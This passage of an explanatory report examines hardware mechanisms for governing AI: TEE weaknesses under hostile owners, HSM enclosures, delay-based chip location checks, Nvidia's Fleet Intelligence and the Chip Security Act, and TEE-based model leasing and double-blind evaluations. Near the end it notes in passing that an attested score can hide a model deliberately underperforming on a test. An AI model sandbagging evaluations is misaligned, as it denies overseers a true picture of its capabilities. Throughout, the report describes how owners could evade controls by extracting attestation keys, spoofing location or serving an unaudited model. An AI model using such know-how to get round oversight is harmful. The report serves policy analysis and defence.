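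An owner has both from the start. Several blockchain projects use enclaves to constrain owners anyway. They let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, so that participants can trust the hardware instead of each other. Chuang and colleagues tested some of these projects. They found that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month on Ethereum, could profit from other people's transactions without detection. The researchers also obtained the master key that protects every user's contracts in Secret, a network whose currency had a market value of $57 million. A dishonest operator in these networks is in the same position as an AI developer who owns its chips and wants to evade a rule.

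The attacks are also cheap by Ansari's standard that evasion should cost more than compliance. Earlier work had put the cost of a physical attack on server memory at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. A server with eight leading GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The published figures exclude skilled labour. The $159 for DDRop, for example, covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten, but not research or assembly. A company would also risk fines and exposure by informers. Still, the cost of equipment is no longer a barrier, and an enclave doesn't reliably leave evidence for an inspector to find later, so it also fails Ansari's weaker standard for states.

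These attacks are the closest thing to a test of enclaves under a hostile owner, which is a new environment in NASA's sense. The enclaves failed that test, regardless of their record in commercial clouds.

The remaining defence is to know where the processor is. Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and says that platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain projects have started to check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and that some accept only processors on an approved list. This defence works if the data centre's operator is honest. If the operator is suspected, someone else has to guard the building or inspect the machines.

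### Modules built for hostile hands

An HSM stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to check PINs and authorise card payments, and the companies that vouch for websites use them to sign certificates. The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and adopts the requirements of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. It has four levels of physical security:

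| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unprotected secrets |

Level 4 is meant for places with no physical protection of their own. The envelope has to work even when the module has no outside power, so these devices usually contain a battery. They must also react to temperatures and voltages outside their normal range, which an attacker might use to cause errors, and resist other attempts to induce faults. A typical design wraps the circuit board in a mesh of fine conductors and fills the space around it with resin. If a drill or blade breaks a conductor, a sensor erases the keys.

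Security modules vary widely in price, and manufacturers often don't publish prices. A small module that plugs into a USB port costs several hundred dollars, while the network appliances that banks and cloud companies use can cost tens of thousands. They offer little general computing power for the price. IBM's 4758, which in the late 1990s became the first device to pass validation at Level 4 of an earlier version of the standard, had a processor comparable to the Intel 486, which was already about a decade old. Modern modules are much faster, and a high-end one can produce thousands of signatures a second, but signing with a key of a few hundred or thousand bytes takes far less work than running a large language model.

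The 4758 also shows that an enclosure can't protect against flaws in the software it contains. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge found a flaw in the banking software that IBM supplied for the module. An insider with certain permissions and about $1,000 of extra equipment could use the module's commands to extract a bank's keys. The attack didn't require opening the enclosure, so the sensors had nothing to detect. The Level 4 validation covered the hardware and the basic software that started it, but not the banking program, which IBM later corrected. A sealed module that enforced rules on AI would need every command it accepts checked for such flaws, especially since its owner could study it for years.

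### Enclosing an accelerator

An HSM-style enclosure around a data-centre accelerator would address the attacks on memory, since an attacker couldn't reach the circuits without destroying the keys. But engineers would first have to get the heat out. An HSM on a server card uses a few tens of watts, whereas an Nvidia B200 can use about 1,000, and the mesh and resin around a module conduct heat poorly. Liquid cooling could carry the heat away, but the pipes would have to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in.

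Power raises a related problem. The chip's core runs at about one volt, so 1,000 watts requires roughly 1,000 amps. Engineers could put the equipment that lowers the voltage inside the enclosure, which adds more heat, or leave it outside, where the owner can interfere with the supply. The sensors must also distinguish interference from normal operation. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models says that tens of thousands of GPUs can start or stop drawing power together, instantly changing a data centre's consumption by tens of megawatts. A false alarm from such a change would erase the keys on an honest user's chip.

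The cables are harder to enclose than the chip. An HSM needs only a low-bandwidth connection for signing requests, but a B200 exchanges up to 1.8 terabytes a second with other GPUs. Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack contains more than 5,000 copper cables for this traffic. An envelope could surround the rack, or the chips could encrypt everything that leaves a smaller envelope. Nvidia already encrypts these links on Blackwell, with the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured. The CPU and its memory would need protection too, because TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation through the CPU.

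Repair may be the most persistent difficulty. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72, or about four a day in total. Not every fault requires a new part, but technicians in a large data centre regularly open machines, and a tamper-responding enclosure would react to a repair as it would to an attack. The owner could discard the whole sealed unit or send it to a trusted workshop that can install new keys. Both options cost more as the enclosure gets bigger, because one failed part would take many working chips out of service. The workshop would become a target, because anyone who controlled it could open chips as an authorised repairer.

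Erasing the keys also achieves less on an AI accelerator than on a bank's hardware security module. A thief steals the module for its keys, so erasing them removes the reason for the theft. An AI chip that lost its attestation key could no longer prove anything to a regulator, but its owner could still use it to train models unless it was also designed to stop working when the key was erased.

A smaller enclosure around only the keys and the circuits that sign reports would avoid most of the heat and repair problems, but it would not solve the problem of corrupt input that O'Gara and colleagues raise. The flexHEG proposal therefore calls for enclosing the accelerator as well as the processor that checks it.

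Chipmakers build physical protection into products when the customer expects to lose control of them. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips, which process data in equipment such as vehicles and aircraft. *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* (TechPowerUp) reports that AMD promises protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that part of the defence covers the back of the silicon. AMD excludes such attacks from the threat model of its server processors but designs against them in this market. However, these chips are much smaller than a data-centre accelerator and don't need thousands of cables to work together, so the announcement doesn't show that the same defences would work at the heat and scale of AI training.

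## Checking where AI chips are

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has no dependable way to tell where a chip goes after the first sale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any of these steps. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Investigators and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but researchers have to guess how many remain hidden, so the true number of chips could be quite different.

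If AI chips could prove roughly where they are, officials would have a lead whenever one turned up in the wrong country or stopped responding. A think-tank study discussed this idea in 2024, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced it as a condition for some customers. It requires less of the hardware than most proposals for governing AI, because the main measurement is a length of time and physics limits how far an owner can falsify it.

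### How a delay limits distance

In a delay-based location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. The server is called a landmark. No signal can outrun light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The round-trip time is divided by two because the signal travels both ways. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way.

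Suppose a company sells a chip to a data centre in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from it. If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in either place. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds at the full speed of light and about 26 through a perfectly straight fibre.

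A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and the chip's own processing all add time. If delays push the Malaysian chip's reply to 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 4,500 km, which includes most of China. The checker can send many messages and keep the fastest reply, since a single fast one is enough. But that reply shows only where the chip was at that moment, so the checks have to continue for as long as the location matters.

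The checker also needs to know which chip answered, because otherwise any computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The chip therefore signs each challenge with its private key, as in remote attestation. Forwarding the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen would not go unnoticed, because the detour would delay the reply. Signing also takes time, and each millisecond that the checker can't account for can add as much as 150 km to the limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

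### The case for an imprecise method

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares delay-based checks with two better-known ways of locating a device. The delay-based method is by far the least precise of the three.

| Method | What happens | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | The chip works out its position and reports it | 3–100 m | Someone can fake the signals for about $200, and they may not reach a chip indoors |
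| Nearby networks | The chip reports which phone masts or wifi routers are in range | 50–500 m in most cities | It relies on insecure public infrastructure and usually needs an extra antenna |
| Delay | Landmarks time the chip's replies | 10–1,000 km | It needs a well-placed network of secure landmarks |

Brass and Aarne still preferred it because the person who holds the chip may want to lie about where the chip is. GPS is very accurate when the user is honest, but a dishonest user can cheaply fake the position it reports. They thought GPS and network methods might be enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, but not for anyone with a moderate or strong reason to cheat.

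They also distinguished between locating any chip anywhere in the world and confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country. The first task raises problems that they left unsolved, including where to put the landmarks. The second is easier, since an error of several hundred kilometres often makes no difference. They thought software alone would be enough for the second task, and that it would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is roughly the price of a few servers with eight leading GPUs each.

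Keeping the cost low means accepting wide margins. Real internet traffic is slower than light in a straight fibre, so a checker who knows the usual speeds can draw a smaller circle around each landmark. But this relies on the assumed speed being right, and Brass and Aarne warn that an owner with an unusually fast private connection could make a chip seem closer than it is. The limit set by the speed of light doesn't have this weakness, but it may be too loose to distinguish a permitted country from a forbidden one nearby. Brass and Aarne worked through the case of Japan and China with real data on internet delays.

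A location check is also of little use against a chip that never responds, unless someone is expecting a response. Brass and Aarne therefore recommend combining the checks with a central registry, which might record each chip's identity, buyer and declared location. Investigators would then get a list of chips that stop responding or whose usual response delay suddenly changes. Brass and Aarne judge that this combination would make large-scale deception impractical for most groups other than states.

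### The Chip Security Act

Congress took up the idea in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties followed on May 15. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate version required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

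The sponsors maintained that the technology existed. Reuters had reported that it was not in broad use, but that Google already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres, according to two people with direct knowledge. Google owns both the chips and the buildings, so its tracking does not have to work against an owner who wants to hide the chips' location. In August 2025 a senior US official said the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location, as Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported shortly after China had summoned Nvidia over the issue. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding the text to that year's annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but it did not become law.

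The bill grew more flexible as it moved through Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Its definition of a chip security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits." The Commerce Department would choose among these, so it could carry out the law without putting anything on a chip. It would have one year to impose the requirement, whereas Reuters had described a six-month deadline for regulations in the original plan.

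The requirement is loose. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to relying on periodic audits because a dishonest data centre could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

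The bill would have chips report their location but would not require them to stop working in the wrong place. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the law may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The CAIS Action Fund describes the clause as a prohibition, but as worded it would still allow manufacturers to add such features voluntarily.

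### From an optional service to a condition of business

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025, presenting it as an optional service for keeping data centres running well. Customers would install a program on their servers to send readings on power use, temperature and faults to an online dashboard. The program could not change how the GPUs worked, and Nvidia stressed that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology.

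The service is now called Fleet Intelligence and is free. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects. The service also checks each GPU through attestation, every day or on request. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For the older Hopper chips, the service can display what the server reports but can't verify it by attestation.

How Fleet Intelligence establishes location is less clear. NVIDIA's technical introduction describes attestation and telemetry, with servers grouped by the site where the customer enrolled them, but does not mention landmarks or timed replies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays, but gives few technical details. Attestation can show that a particular GPU is genuine, but the proof is the same whether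 the GPU is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. Without timed replies, the location would depend largely on information that the customer controls.

In November 2026, Nvidia tightened its terms for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, requiring them to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, uses the tool's records in its audits.

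Nvidia's stated purpose had also changed. The company now wanted to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was taking place (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

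Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date, no list of chip models and no penalty for companies that refuse. The number of GPUs covered is about a quarter of the estimated number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The two groups may hardly overlap, because the tool covers customers that Nvidia knows, and a smuggler who buys through a chain of resellers has no reason to install it. The requirement is more useful against a cloud company that buys chips openly and then sends some of them on, because those chips would disappear from its reports.

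### What CSET found

The most thorough comparison of methods comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips* in 2026. Feldgoise explained the results in the interview with Tavenner. The study covered five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre
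- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network-based methods and timed replies

CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria. This is close to the flexible approach in the March version of the bill, but the bill's definition is looser because it includes inventories as well as audits.

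Nvidia describes much of Fleet Intelligence as an inventory tool, a category CSET found insufficiently secure. If it also times replies from chips with protected keys, it could belong to one of the two categories CSET found sufficiently secure. Nvidia has not published enough about the location feature to determine which category it belongs to.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two qualifying methods would detect per dollar. Physical inspections never detected more than software checks. One likely reason is that software can repeat a check almost for free, while every inspection requires a visit. CSET still sees a role for inspectors in following up failed software checks, which don't show whether a chip is in China, in storage or behind a faulty network connection.

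The simulations compare the cost of detecting smuggling but don't estimate how much of it the checks would prevent. Feldgoise expects the cost of evading the checks to make some smugglers give up, but says nobody can know how many. Feldgoise had already made a similar argument to Marketplace (2025). In the same report, John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim was to preserve America's lead in AI.

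Even when a chip's reply is genuine, its timing can locate the chip only to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which relays CSET's findings from another outlet. Timed replies therefore can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, or show whether a chip near the border between Singapore and Malaysia is in one country or the other. This matters little for export rules that treat both countries alike, but it would be a problem for a treaty that limited how many chips each declared site could hold.

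A timed reply also can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. A May 2025 commentary in Tech Policy Press used this to argue against the whole approach. Knowing that a GPU is in Singapore doesn't reveal whether an American firm is using it for routine cloud services or a middleman linked to China is using it to train AI models. Location data can still be useful, because a chip sold for use in Singapore that turns up in Shenzhen is a problem whoever is using it. Remote rental needs separate rules on customers, and Nvidia says it will apply the Commerce Department's new rules worldwide.

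### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that they could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of November 12. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

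Foster's account is weak evidence of what Nvidia believed. He wants the bill to pass, and he said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not reply when MIT Technology Review asked about the account, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also notes. The association has its own interest, because its members would have to pay for the checks and might lose sales. The six companies that endorsed the bill in June may have an interest too, since their business is tracking shipments of sensitive technology. NBC News reported their letter in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

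The two positions are also compatible. An engineer can think it is easy to make a chip answer a message and still doubt that the answers would reliably expose smugglers. In much of the public argument, people treat the claim that the feature is easy to build and the claim that it would reliably expose smugglers as the same claim.

The evidence supports Foster's view that companies can build the checks, so calling them "infeasible" looks too strong. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes existing methods of tracking shipments as mature. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that companies could introduce in about a year, the period the bill allows. Nvidia's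 decision to require Fleet Intelligence also shows that it can collect reports from GPUs on a large scale, although it is uncertain how the location data is produced.

The objection that location checks are untested is harder to dismiss. A demonstration with a willing owner shows that the timing works, but not what happens when the owner has bought the chips illegally and has months to tamper with them. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

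Congress seemed likely to act before anyone settled the question. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that a senior House Republican released the text on December 8 and that the House could vote that week. The text included the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of December 9 the defence bill still needed final votes in both chambers, so the Act was not yet law.

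### How ready the checks are

Fleet Intelligence has reached TRL 9 as a monitoring service for willing customers, since it is a finished product in commercial use. A delay-based check on a willing owner's chips is somewhat less mature. The demonstration on H100s and the modest software requirements suggest about TRL 6 or 7, depending on how closely the test resembled a working data centre. The check would reach TRL 9 only after it had a record of successfully checking exports, and neither Nvidia nor BIS has published one.

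Location checks that withstand a hostile owner are much further away. Timing would still limit how far away the responding computer could be, because no signal travels faster than light. But if someone extracts the key that identifies the chip, a computer in Singapore can answer for a GPU in Shenzhen, and the landmark will record a fast and correctly signed reply. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel's processors. It did not extract any from Nvidia's GPUs, but Nvidia promises protection only against basic physical attacks.

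If a registry requires a separate response from every GPU, a smuggler would have to extract a key from each one. That might be worth the trouble for a few dozen chips, but it would be a large undertaking for a cluster of 10,000. A state might find an easier way if it could compromise the keys during manufacture.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences between chips instead of by a stored key. An attacker can't simply copy these differences out of memory. The method recognised the right GPU up to 100% of the time, but only in small-scale tests, and a regulator would need it to work across hundreds of thousands of chips as they age and change temperature. This is a laboratory proof of concept, so a location check that resists a determined owner is at about TRL 3.

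Many smugglers could avoid the check by leaving the software off or blocking its messages, and the GPU would keep training models at full speed. BIS would learn that the chip was not reporting and who had bought it, which could lead investigators to a dishonest reseller, but the chip itself might already be beyond their reach. Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act would stop the chip from working. That would require hardware that needs continuing permission to run, which Foster plans to address in a separate bill on operating licences.

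## Evaluating and serving models inside trusted hardware

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not which model it is running or whether anyone has tested that model. TEEs on existing chips can supply some of this information. Researchers have used them to lease a model to an untrusted customer, and to test a company's secret model with an outsider's secret questions. Several companies also use them to serve AI models to the public.

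### A leased model with an off-switch

*Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, by the AI privacy startup Mithril Security, describes an early prototype called AIGovTool. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In the paper's scenario, a custodian owns a valuable model and a borrower wants to run it on the borrower's own premises. The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, track how much the borrower uses the model, and be able to stop that use.

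The custodian ships the borrower a server with an Intel SGX enclave that does not yet contain the model. When the enclave starts, it sends an attestation report to the custodian's own server. If the report shows the right program in a genuine enclave, the custodian sends the model in a form that only the enclave can decrypt. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user is still within an agreed quota. If the custodian turns off its own server, the enclave refuses every query.

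The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and is tiny compared with a modern language model. Mithril gave no speed figures and no longer maintains the software underneath the prototype. Counting queries measures use reasonably well for X-rays, which all take about the same amount of computation, but less well for language models, where a query can range from a sentence to a whole book.

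The borrower also owns the hardware, and SGX was not designed to withstand a hostile owner. The WireTap attack extracted an attestation key on servers with the same type of memory. A borrower who did the same could pose as a genuine enclave and receive the model unprotected, without the quota or the off-switch.

Leasing has attracted new commercial interest. The company OPAQUE has published an open format, the Weight Custody Manifest, that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains how a model's owner can use the manifest to release weights only to an approved serving program on a customer's machines. But Pogorelec (2026) writes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. The demonstration therefore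 tests the rules for releasing a model but not the hardware that would enforce them.

### A private test of a private model

When an outside evaluator sends questions through a developer's ordinary service, the developer can see them, and they may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The evaluator could ask for the model's weights instead, but developers rarely hand them over. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

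A TEE can hold both sides' secrets at once. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model rarely gives toxic answers, and an auditor has 500 private prompts for testing this. The test would go as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the prompts and on the program that will mark the answers.
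2. An empty TEE starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys. It issues an attestation that ties the public key to the image.
3. The developer and the auditor each check that attestation. The developer then encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the prompts and the marking program.
4. The TEE decrypts everything and takes a fingerprint of each item. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops the model and the marking program from interfering with the rest of the TEE's software.
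5. The marking program produces a single result, such as the percentage of toxic answers.
6. The TEE signs a statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the prompts and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.

Anyone can then check the score, but the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the prompts.

A developer could still have a safe model tested and then serve a different one. Schnabl and colleagues therefore add a stage in which the developer serves the model from a TEE. The TEE compares the model's fingerprint with that of the audited model and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the score.

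The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on an ordinary Nvidia GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for a CPU without an enclave compared with the GPU.

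Most of the delay came from using a CPU. The enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of CPU cores without protection, although it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger rented machine. GPU TEEs, which Nvidia already sold, avoid most of the delay.

### The first tests with real secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software called PySyft, had already tried an evaluation on a GPU in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In place of a secret model and secret data, the partners used GPT-2, an old open model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the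 rest agreeing on what to run.

On August 27, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which the developer and the evaluators both had real secrets. Google DeepMind let two outside organisations evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The non-profit AVERI used prompts from the AILuminate benchmark on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on harmful content relevant to Singapore.

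The model ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. Google has not published the model's size, but the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, a common format. Unlike the Cambridge prototype, this system gave AVERI the model's encrypted answers, and AVERI's staff decrypted and scored them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

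| Prototype | Model | Hardware | What it was meant to prove, and to whom | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGovTool | COVIDNet | Intel SGX | To the model's owner: an approved program guards the weights and enforces the quota | Not reported |
| Attestable Audits | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Amazon Nitro, CPU only | To regulators and users: this model received this score | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU |
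| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2 | H100 with AMD SEV-SNP | To both organisations: only code they had approved would run | 28 minutes in all, about 1 of them for transfer and computation |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | H100 with Intel TDX | To both sides: an approved environment kept their secrets | Not measured |

For the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% overhead. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than hardware speed.

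### What the evaluator still takes on trust

AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. OpenMined's design lets a company hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. Gemini relied on Google's own functions, which were too much work to replace for the pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

It also could not reproduce the software's fingerprint. Google publishes the source code of the operating system inside the TEE, but building it requires private signing keys, so an outsider can't build an identical copy. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

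Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud operator and the verifier. A TEE is supposed to protect a customer unless the cloud operator colludes with the chipmaker, but a physical attack such as DDRop needs no help from the chipmaker. Nothing suggests that Google attacked its own servers, and it would have a lot to lose by doing so, but the pilot is better evidence of protection against accidental leaks than against a developer determined to cheat. The 2024 pilot avoided this conflict of interest by using Microsoft's cloud.

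A genuine attestation can also accompany a misleading score. In the Cambridge test, the model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, but 57.4% when Schnabl and colleagues excluded answers that the marking program couldn't read. An auditor who received only the first number would not know that some answers were marked wrong because of their formatting. The TEE can also prove that a compressed model came from a particular larger one, but not that the two behave alike. The TEE will also sign the result if a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

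Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an evaluation on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This would make it harder to get a false score accepted but put the secrets at more risk, because breaking any one TEE could reveal them.

### Services that already run models in TEEs

Commercial services provide the best evidence that models can run in TEEs on a large scale. Apple has deployed Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a user's device. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for the same purpose, calls Apple's design the state of the art. Microsoft's Azure runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).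 Google Cloud offers developers a tool that checks a server's attestation before an app sends it an encrypted prompt.

Other systems are harder to check or less complete. *OpenPcc* finds the guarantees of Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor the finished program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks, but *OpenPcc* notes that it came without software others could deploy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 announcement that it was testing private inference.

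Some smaller companies serve models only from TEEs. One of them, Phala, was receiving about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers. OpenRouter stopped sending requests to Phala in November 2026 after a researcher's test revealed a breach. Phala had left the breached server in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. That same month, an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI, a similar company, through a flaw in software inside the TEE.

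Neither attacker had to break the chip's protection. An attacker would not have needed to break it either to exploit a flaw that the security firm Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's AI service, where the attestation did not cover some of the configuration data. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious host could have read users' messages while the attestation still appeared valid. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed the flaw.

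Publishing the code helps only if someone competent reads it. Miller knows of just one professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and a related service, Venice. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw that could let a Venice insider read the model's answers.

These services use TEEs to protect users' data, the model's weights or both, but not to enforce safety rules. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the same two purposes for its design. A request for help with a cyberattack gets the same privacy as a medical question. Any refusal comes from the model's training or an ordinary filter, and the provider could remove either.

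### Monitoring on confidential virtual machines

A regulator could, however, require a filter and use attestation to check that it was in place. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues for building on commercial services in this way. Gloria Z wrote the essay as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The essay does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

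A private AI service already uses attestation to show users which program handles their prompts. Gloria Z proposes that this program also screen every prompt for misuse, control who has access to the model and record how much computation each job uses. An auditor would review the program and check that the machines were running it, without reading anyone's conversations.

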